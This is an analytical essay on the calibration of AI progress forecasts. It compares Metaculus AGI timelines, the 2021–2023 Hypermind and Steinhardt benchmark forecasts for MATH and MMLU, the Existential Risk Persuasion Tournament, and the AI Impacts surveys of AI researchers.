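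During 2025 the range grew from 4.1 to 4.4 years and the probability of a date after 2200 rose from 1.0% to 2.3%, which may reflect a small but real increase in uncertainty. If so, the increase followed slower progress than forecasters had expected, because the median date from March 2023 was passing without the question resolving. By July 2026 the range had narrowed to 3.1 years.

### The record for general AI

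The early history of question 5121 is patchier. 80,000 Hours puts its 2020 median about 50 years away. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (World Economic Forum, 2023), written in November 2022, gives a median of 2040 for "Artificial General Intelligence" and adds that timelines had shortened by about a decade that spring. That median is almost certainly from 5121, because a review of AI timelines by Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 for the question a month earlier. Later quartiles come from stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* and from the related questions listed on Anthony's page.

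| Date of forecast | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Range (years) | Ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | – | – | – | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2022 | – | mid-2057 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
| 11 Oct 2022 | – | 2039 | – | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2022 | – | 2040 | – | – | – | World Economic Forum |
| 24 Mar 2023, after GPT-4 | – | about 2033 | – | – | – | Leong |
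| Spring 2023 | – | Oct 2031 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
| 22 Dec 2024, just after o3 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 15.7 | 7.1 | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 | 8.1 | Metaculus |
| Late 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 | 6.7 | Anthony |
| Feb 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – | – | – | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 Mar 2026 | – | Aug 2032 | – | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
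| Jul 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8.6 | 6.1 | Metaculus |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next four months the median moved about seven years closer. According to Epoch AI's review, in October 2022 the crowd gave general AI a 10% chance by 2025, 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 83% by 2100 and 90% by 2193. Epoch AI interpolated some of these numbers. Drawing straight lines between them gives a rough estimate of the quartiles, about 2029 and 2080, which makes the later quartile roughly 9 times as far away as the earlier one. By December 2024 that ratio was 7.1, so over the period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast probably narrowed a little even relative to the time left.

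The crowd came to give very late dates less probability. It had given a 10% chance to dates after 2193, but by December 2024 it gave only 2.7% to dates after 2199, and two months later 1.7%. That makes sense, because fast progress counts against the slowest scenarios. It also means that the crowd responded to the largest AI news of the period by narrowing the late end of its distribution.

Some readers treated the falling median as a trend. In the discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one of them fitted a straight line to the history of question 5121 and found that the predicted date was getting 5.5 years closer with every calendar year. Extending the line gave an arrival date for general AI of 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards was steeper, at 16 years per calendar year, and gave a date of 31 October 2023. Anyone who trusted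 either line should have moved their own forecast immediately. Others in the thread saw one steep drop in early 2022, then a noisy median that was flat or falling slightly. They were right about the noise, since the median had moved from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022.

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 December 2024. In the two months after the 22 December reading, the median moved 21 months closer and the 75th percentile five years closer. The range narrowed by more than four years, while the ratio rose from 7.1 to 8.1. The ratio is a poor guide here because the 25th percentile was only 20 months away. The time to the 75th percentile was 2.6 times the time to the median both before and after. There is no sign that o3, or anything else that winter, made the crowd less certain.

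The dates then moved later again. 80,000 Hours says that the 25th percentile and the median both rose by two years in the year to February 2026, though the median rose by closer to three if measured from the reading of 22 February 2025. This reversal provides the best comparison in the record, because the median was 7.0 years away in December 2024 and 7.6 years away in late 2025, so the two forecasts have nearly the same horizon. Their ranges were 15.7 and 16.7 years, an increase in line with the slightly longer wait.

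By July 2026 the median was only 4.3 years away and the range had halved to 8.6 years. Dividing the range by the time to the median gives 2.2, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0 for the four rows with full quartiles. The crowd moved its date by years in both directions, but the range stayed nearly proportional to the time to the median, so it did not widen in relative terms, which is the suitable scale for dates. That isn't obviously a mistake, since ranges of 9 to 17 years were wide enough to include every later median in the table.

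### Newcomers and old forecasts

The 2026 crowd is mostly different people from the 2020 crowd. In the month before Leong's April 2022 post, the number of forecasters on question 3479 rose from 284 to 354, and one reader asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. On Metaculus, adding roughly the square root of the existing number of forecasters can move the median substantially. Here that would be 17 to 19 people, so the 70 newcomers could have produced the whole drop in the median. A participant in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave the same warning that month. Question 5121 had 314 forecasters in October 2022, according to Epoch AI, and 1,437 by December 2024, according to Metaculus, so nearly four-fifths of the later group had joined after the first count. None of these sources tracks the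 same individuals over time.

Forecasts that people never revisit are a particular problem for date questions because they can leave probability on dates that have already passed. In December 2024 the crowd's distribution for 3479 still had 0.4% of its probability before March 2020. The quartiles from July 2026 suggest the problem had become worse. Taken literally, they gave weakly general AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 23 September, about two months away. More likely, some forecasts still had probability on past dates. If a tenth of the total was in the past, the crowd's real 25th percentile would be the later date that the site labels as the 32.5th percentile. Correcting for this would lower the time-left ratios for 3479, possibly by a lot.

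The site's forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. In a third question, forecasters predict how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence. Superintelligence should be at least as hard to build as the system in 5121, so this gap should be at least as long as the one between 3479 and 5121. In late 2025 the crowd's median for the gap to superintelligence was 33 months, but the medians for 3479 and 5121 were 68 months apart. By July 2026 the figures were 28 and 38 months. The difference between two medians doesn't have to equal the median difference, and only about 350 people had answered the third question, but a single careful forecaster would not have left a discrepancy this large.

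Forecasters may also have changed how they read the criteria. One reader who replied to Leong in 2022 thought AI had "already almost solved" the four tasks in question 3479. After GPT-4 came out, Matuschak considered it a weak form of AGI but noted that Metaculus had stronger criteria. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance that whatever system settles question 5121 won't deserve the name AGI. As chatbots improve, people may demand more from "reliably" passing a Turing test, or worry more about the limit on SAT exams. Either would push the date later even if their view of AI hadn't changed, and could explain part of the drift in 2025.

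### How resolved AI questions turned out

Both questions are still open, so the best evidence on whether the crowd's ranges are too narrow comes from other AI questions that have resolved. An early examination covered all 259 questions in Metaculus' AI categories. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because later forecasts are easier and would have made the crowd look more accurate. Sixteen numeric questions had resolved and had clear implications for the speed or safety of AI progress. Only two of the outcomes fell inside the crowd's interquartile range, compared with an expected eight for a calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get two or fewer about once in 480 tries.

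Half of the 16 outcomes pointed to faster or less safe progress than predicted, and half to slower or safer progress. The crowd therefore had little overall bias to correct by shifting its forecasts, but its misses were scattered widely enough to call for wider ranges. Both hits were counts of research papers, which follow fairly smooth trends. One miss involved a jump in graphics card prices caused by bitcoin mining, which has little to do with AI and is easy to leave out of a forecast.

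The date questions in that examination are harder to interpret. Seven of 41 had resolved, five of them before the crowd's 25th percentile, but among long-running questions, those about events that happen early always resolve first. Of the five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the examination, only two had happened. The crowd was better calibrated on the 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected under perfect calibration. It still expected about 17 of the developments to occur, and 11 did.

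Metaculus later analysed a larger set, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric or date questions, and averaged each score over the question's lifetime. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. For the numeric and date questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the outcome be below this value?" The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range.

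That is good evidence that the crowd knew something, but it hardly tests the width of its forecasts. Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 100 and the outcome is 55. Someone who was certain of exactly 50 scores 0.05, and someone who spread their probability evenly across the range scores 0.086. Lower scores are better, so the first forecast scores better even though it ruled out the actual outcome. One of the researchers behind the analysis told a reader that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst. The site's other forecast, which is weighted by forecasters' records and then made more extreme, did worse than the crowd on these questions, at 0.103.

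These studies mostly cover shorter periods than the two questions about general AI. The yes-or-no questions in the first study all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. A crowd can give ranges that are too narrow for next year's hardware and still give sensible quartiles for the 2030s, especially when those quartiles span a decade. But the 16 numeric questions weaken the case for assuming that a crowd that keeps its ranges in proportion started with the right proportion.

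## The missed benchmark forecasts of 2022 and the forecasts that followed

A benchmark forecast can be checked within a year, unlike the Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for cash prizes. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the four scores for 2022 were far above the forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters could then predict the 2023 scores again, and Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd published their own forecasts. Together, these forecasts are as close to a before-and-after test as any record in AI forecasting.

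### The contest and the miss

The MATH benchmark contains problems from high school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the computer science students who tried the problems for MATH's creators scored between 40% and 90%. The best AI model scored about 7% in early 2021. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, so the creators expected that solving the problems would require new algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

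MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and an expert in each subject would score about 90%. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video, and a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 with pictures that an adversary has altered to fool the system.

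The contest stayed open until the end of September 2021. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four target years, with more money for later years. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so a forecast for one benchmark in one year paid about $20 on average.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
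| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% intervals, and the other two results were within them. Planned Obsolescence reports that forecasters had considered even a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years early. When Steinhardt saw the 52% forecast in 2021, he was startled by how high it was, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%.

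The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of Google's general language model PaLM trained further on technical papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva worked through each problem in steps many times and gave the answer it reached most often. With only one attempt at each problem, it would have scored around 33%, still far above the forecast.

Google published the result on 30 June 2022, deadline day, which Steinhardt says was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high. When one paper can raise a record by 43 points, a good forecast for a fixed day should probably have two peaks, one near the existing record in case nobody publishes a serious attempt and one much higher. The crowd's forecast had a single narrow peak between the two. The rise on MMLU was more gradual. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60%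 in December 2021, already above the crowd's median, and its Chinchilla reached 67.5% the following March.

The four misses average 11.6 points, with a standard deviation of 18 points. A forecaster who gave all four equal weight would therefore have had reason to both raise and widen her next forecasts. Four benchmarks are a small sample, though, and MATH accounts for most of both numbers.

### Whether Hypermind's website was to blame

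Hypermind capped the standard deviation forecasters could enter, and the cap varied by question. Some of the overprecision in the 2021 forecasts may therefore have come from the cap. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, complained about the cap in 2021, before any of the questions had resolved. He wanted to make all his forecasts in the contest substantially wider and told readers to pay attention mostly to his medians.

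Lifland later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result if Hypermind hadn't capped the width of forecasts. His MATH forecast was narrower than the cap allowed, although he would have given high scores more probability if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus lets people do. Even then, he was 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile.

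Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group, which he chose for its track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast using a tool that didn't limit the shape of the distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for MATH in 2026. A forecast from the group for 2022 would presumably have put that score much further out in the tail. So the cap may explain part of the miss on MMLU but very little of the one on MATH.

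Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* gives two other reasons. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models, and he gave too little weight to how quickly AI had mastered earlier language benchmarks. AI passed the human score on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half. He still finished 70th of 146 in the contest, slightly above average, because nearly everyone missed the same two questions.

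The AI researcher Owain Evans argued after the miss that the MATH forecasts should have been wider. Researchers had tried only a few models on the benchmark, and the best score on an earlier benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged he was saying this in hindsight.

Lifland found a similar problem in his forecasts on other subjects. The outcomes of Metaculus questions fell in the extreme tails of his distributions too often, though his probabilities for yes-or-no events were well calibrated. To correct for this, he adds a very wide distribution with a small weight, which allows for causes he hasn't thought of. This lengthens the tails but barely moves the quartiles.

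### Three forecasts for 2023

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva's release, and eventually attracted 60 forecasters. Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July, and Hypermind's new round closed on 14 August. All three had horizons of about 11 months, compared with nine months for the 2021 contest, so the time left before the deadline doesn't explain much of any difference in the width of the forecasts.

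Steinhardt and his research group made his forecast in an hour. For MATH, they first counted how often labs had published leading language models or work aimed at mathematics, and estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress in the coming year. Next they listed ways to improve on Minerva. For example, it used a crude vote to choose among its own answers. A smaller version of Minerva produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts at least 68% of the time, far more often than the vote picked one. The group's median forecast was that a serious attempt would raise the score by 21 points, to 71%.

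They also considered the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that pace, the record would reach 85% by June 2023, but they expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, which again gave 71%. Steinhardt noted that he had underestimated progress before, and he settled on 73% after seeing a higher median on Metaculus. For MMLU, he gave an 18% chance that no new leading model would appear, in which case the score would probably stay below about 74%.

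He got wide ranges from these calculations without having to decide how much the 2022 miss should widen them. The lower tail came from the chance that nobody would make progress, and much of the upper tail came from the chance that progress wouldn't slow at all.

| Forecaster and benchmark | Median | Other percentiles | Result | Where the result fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt, MATH | 73% | 10th: 55%; 90th: 90% | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
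| Steinhardt, MMLU | 82% | 25th: 77%; 75th: 89% | 86.4% | 66th percentile |
| Metaculus, MATH | 74% | 75th: 83% | 69.6% | Somewhat below the median |
| Metaculus, MMLU | Close to Steinhardt's | – | 86.4% | Somewhat above the median |
| Hypermind, MATH | 64.1% | – | 69.6% | Inside the range |
| Hypermind, MMLU | 72.5% | – | 86.4% | Far above the range |

The medians are from mid-July 2022, a month before Hypermind's round closed. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) gives the results and the percentiles at which they fell. It ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecasts and Hypermind last.

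### Whether the median or the width did the work

Steinhardt's ranges were much wider than those of the 2021 contest. If his MMLU forecast follows a bell curve in log-odds, its quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.65. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 MMLU forecast must have had a standard deviation of at most 0.27, because its 90% interval excluded 67.5%. But these forecasts came from different people, and Steinhardt had published no distribution in 2021, so nobody can say how much he widened his own ranges.

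He would have done fairly well even without the extra width, because his medians missed by only 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU. If he had kept those medians but used the widest distributions consistent with the 2021 results, the MATH score would still have been comfortably inside his 90% interval, and the MMLU score would have been at about his 89th percentile instead of his 66th. His forecasts held up mostly because his medians were better, though the extra width kept the MMLU result from falling near the edge of his interval.

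Steinhardt's wide range would have mattered more if the rules had been looser. OpenAI set the MATH record of 69.6% with a version of GPT-4. Using a second model to pick the best of many solutions added about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded that result because of the data OpenAI had trained on. A score of about 80% would have been near Steinhardt's 70th percentile. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that lets it run code. That score would have been at his 80th percentile, but outside a 90% interval with the same median that was as narrow as in 2021. Readers of his post disagreed about whether such tools should count, and one pointed to an earlier clarification that ruled out calculators.

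Metaculus forecasters also did well mainly because their medians were accurate. They expected slightly faster progress than Steinhardt did, which made their median a little less accurate than his on MATH and more accurate on MMLU. Their upper quartile for MATH was nine points above their median, so a miss of 4.4 points was unremarkable.

Hypermind's forecast was much more accurate on MATH than on MMLU. On MATH, the crowd had raised its median for June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. The result was 5.5 points higher. It fell inside the range because the crowd had raised its median so far, even though the range was narrower than Steinhardt's or Metaculus'. On MMLU, the median was 15 points higher than the previous year's forecast, but the result was another 14 points above it, and the range was too narrow to include it. In log-odds, this miss was about twice as large as the previous year's miss on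 MMLU.

The Hypermind crowd could have anticipated part of this. Chinchilla held the MMLU record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the benchmark. A system with the better of the two scores in each area would have reached 74.2%, so the crowd's median for the following summer was below what existing methods could already achieve in combination. Steinhardt said at the time that the median was too low. Wider intervals would also have helped. If the Hypermind forecast had kept its median but matched the width of Steinhardt's, 86.4% would have been at roughly its 90th percentile.

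In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a contest participant suggested that Hypermind did poorly because its forecasters seemed less well informed and because the site displayed the current record, which may have held their predictions down. The commenter also wondered whether the crowd forecast still included predictions from 2021 that nobody had updated. Such outdated predictions can't have had much influence on the MATH forecast, since its median for the same date had tripled, but they might have affected the MMLU forecast.

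On 2 August 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 88.9%, with a 15% chance of a score above 95% and a 7% chance of one above 97.5%. If the upper half of this forecast follows a bell curve in log-odds, its standard deviation is between 0.83 and 1.07, compared with 0.80 for the July 2022 forecast. Both forecasts were made about 11 months ahead, so the crowd had kept the width of its forecast in log-odds about the same or increased it slightly, even though the range had shrunk a lot in percentage points. This was reasonable because the previous year's result had landed close to the crowd's median.

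### A tournament that straddled Minerva

During the same months, 169 people were forecasting AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and related subjects. They forecast first alone and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and could earn money for both accuracy and persuading others.

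XPT participants forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. The typical participant submitted a first forecast in July and a final one in October, so news of Minerva had time to spread in between. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Anyone who knew this and still put their 95th percentile at 55% would have been almost certain that the record would rise by less than five points in about two years. More likely, most of them hadn't heard of Minerva's score. Steinhardt says they may also have run out of time, and that the experts, whose first forecasts were much higher, may simply have heard the news sooner.

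By October the superforecasters had raised that 95th percentile to somewhere between 89% and 95%. These limits follow from the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, which gave a 25% chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Steinhardt used this forecast in place of the result, which wasn't yet known. The table compares the final forecasts for 2024. "AI experts" are the participants with expertise in AI.

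| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Steinhardt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median for MATH | Below 80% | 80% | 80.7% |
| 95th percentile for MATH | 89–95% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Chance of exceeding it, according to Metaculus | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| The same chance for MMLU | 50% | 30% | – |

Ideally, each of these chances would be 5%. The superforecasters left more room between their median and their 95th percentile than the AI experts did, but a high score was still more likely to exceed their 95th percentile because their whole distribution was too low, with a median several points behind.

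Steinhardt and the AI experts had almost the same median, so comparing them isolates the effect of how wide their ranges were. The upper part of Steinhardt's range was only 12% longer in percentage points but 43% longer in log-odds, which halved the chance of a score above the range. He attributes the difference to practice, because novices tend to underestimate how wide such an interval has to be. The result of a related Metaculus question supports his wider range. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the record at the start of 2025, which was 94.8%. That is almost exactly the experts' 95th percentile and well below Steinhardt's, although the later deadline gave AI more time.

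### Disagreement over the date of advanced AI

The XPT also asked when an advanced AI system would arrive. Its requirements were stricter than those of Metaculus question 3479 and looser than those of 5121, combining the two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge* with questions from many fields and job-interview programming problems. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' final median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' as 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

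The organisers measured how far apart people's median dates were at the beginning and at the end. The standard deviation of these dates fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. For a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and more than tripled among AI experts.

Neither change shows whether individuals became more or less certain. The figures for AI experts are also unreliable, because only nine experts answered the date question and only five answered the one about Bostrom, so one person with an unusual view could account for most of the increase. Participants also dropped out, at rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The announcement reports that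 few participants changed their minds about the risks, even among the most active.

The intervals do allow a comparison with Metaculus. Measured from October 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was about 8 times as far away as their 5th, and the AI experts' was about 12 times as far. If the logarithm of the time left follows a bell curve, these correspond to time-left ratios of about 2.3 and 2.8. The Metaculus crowd's ratio for question 5121 was roughly 9 in the same month. Disagreement among forecasters explains part of the gap, since the XPT figures are medians of individual percentiles and mostly leave it out. The gap is still large, which suggests that the typical participant was much surer of the date than the group's range of opinion justified.

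Agreement didn't always bring the forecasts closer to the truth. The experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. The Planned Obsolescence post forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started well above the superforecasters and come down after discussion, while the superforecasters had gone up only a little. The final medians for 2024 were $65 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters. By one rough estimate, GPT-4 had already cost about $60 million.

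Some participants blamed the format. Several described slow exchanges of written comments among people who hardly knew each other. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the nearly three-month discussion had produced most of its value in the first couple of weeks. He found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

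The participants' answers could also change considerably with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI", defined as economic growth above 15% in a year, would arrive by 2070. When asked directly about growth above 15%, the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance by 2100. The event is the same and the deadline is 30 years later, so the second probability should have been at least as high. Differences of a percentage point or so matter for unlikely outcomes, where a forecaster is deciding between probabilities such as 1% and 5%.

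### The tournament's scores in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI capabilities. Besides MATH and MMLU, these covered QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

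| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, three of the four outcomes were inside the superforecasters' 90% intervals, which leave 5% above the top, and all four were inside the experts'. That is a clear improvement on the 2021 contest. (The experts' 21.4% for MATH looks too high for a score of 94.8%, which was at the very top of their range, so the institute may have scored an earlier result or averaged people with very different views.)

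All four outcomes also showed faster progress than the superforecasters' median forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would see four independent results in the top 20.1% of their distributions about once in 600 tries. AI results are seldom independent, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than those odds imply, but it still suggests that their medians were too low. They had widened or shifted their distributions enough to keep the benchmark scores in range, but would have had to shift them further upward to make those scores unsurprising.

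The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Because there were large errors in both directions, forecasters should use wider ranges when they move to a technology where they don't yet know which way they tend to err. The AI errors alone would only suggest that they should expect faster progress.

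The Olympiad was the biggest surprise of the four, and forecasters had already moved their dates for it earlier after Minerva. The Metaculus median went from about ten years away to seven. Lifland moved his forecast from 2047 to 2033, or from 25 years away to 11. AI reached gold-medal level three years after these revisions.

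## Surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

Only nine AI experts in the XPT forecast a date for advanced AI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, surveyed far more experts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly the same questions each time. The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey opened seven months after it released GPT-4. Comparing these two surveys is the best available way to measure how published AI researchers changed their forecasts over that period.

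### The three rounds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in May and June 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) surveyed a second sample from the same two conferences between 12 June and 3 August 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which added four venues and offered each respondent $50. Respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample probably didn't change the results much. AI Impacts had listed no further round on its blog by the end of 2025.

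Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", which is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

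The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reaches 10% and 50%, with the number of years left in brackets.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Machine intelligence, 10% | 2025 (9) | 2029 (7) | 2027 (4) |
| Machine intelligence, 50% | 2061 (45) | 2060 (38) | 2047 (24) |
| Time to 50% ÷ time to 10% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
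| All labour, 10% | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| All labour, 50% | 2138 (122) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |
| Time to 50% ÷ time to 10% | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

GPT-3 came out between the first two rounds, but the 50% date for machine intelligence moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the larger shift. Grace and colleagues compared the last two rounds with a test that discards extreme answers, and included only respondents who had given dates for set probabilities. The average drop was 12.5 years for machine intelligence, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 17, and 38 years for all labour, with an interval of 13 to 62.

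The forecast for machine intelligence narrowed in calendar years, from 31 years between the 10% and 50% dates in 2022 to 20 years in 2023. Relative to the time left, the spread barely changed, because the waits until both dates shrank by about 40%. The ratio of the 50% wait to the 10% wait rose from 5.4 to 6.0, but this is within rounding error, since a 10% date 4.5 years away instead of 4 would have given 5.3. For the automation of all labour, the ratio rose from 5.1 to 6.6, which is too much to be rounding error. But only 202 people answered that question in 2022, and the ratio had been 6.1 in 2016, so the 2022 figure may just have been unusually low.

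These ratios cover only the early half of the forecast. For the later half, the published combined dates allow no similar comparison between rounds.

### How much of the curve is disagreement

Half of the respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The rest give the probability that it will happen within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers and then average the curves. The combined probability for 2040, for example, is the mean of the probabilities that the individual curves give for 2040. The width of the combined forecast therefore includes disagreement between respondents, as with the Metaculus crowd.

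A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were this bad or nearly so. But switching to curves that match all three points barely changed the combined forecast.

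The averaging matters much more. When Adamczewski took the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean, the combined forecast was always narrower. The mean curve for all labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents' curves are still low in 2500, when most are close to 100%. For 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so very few people hold a view near the combined probability of about 50%.

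The charts in these papers also include a band that shows how precisely the analysts have estimated the average curve, so it gets thinner as more people respond. Readers could mistake this band for the width of the forecast. Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band in 2023 comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers' predictions had converged.

### The ranges that individuals gave

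Using the raw answers avoids the curve-fitting and most of the disagreement. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to each question in the first round, and Adamczewski lists them for 2023. The table shows how many years away respondents put each milestone.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% wait ÷ 10% wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine intelligence, 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 6.7 |
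| Machine intelligence, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| All labour, 2016 | 50 | 90 | 200 | 4.0 |
| All labour, 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 2.5 |

For machine intelligence, the typical range widened relative to the time left. Assuming the logarithm of the time left follows a bell curve, the time-left ratio rose from about 2.7 to 3.4. For all labour, the ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. If the surprises of those seven years had made researchers less certain about AI in general, both ratios should have risen.

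The widening for machine intelligence also depends on a single number, the typical wait for a 10% chance. Respondents cut that wait to a third, while they halved the waits for 50% and 90%. If the typical 10% answer in 2023 had been 7 years instead of 5, the ratio of the 90% wait to the 10% wait would have been 7.1, almost the same as in 2016. People like round numbers, so a two-year difference could easily come from rounding.

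Among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, the median answers in 2016 were 10% within 20 years and 30% within 40. In 2023 they were 10% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Both time spans halved, with no sign of wider uncertainty between the 10% and 30% points.

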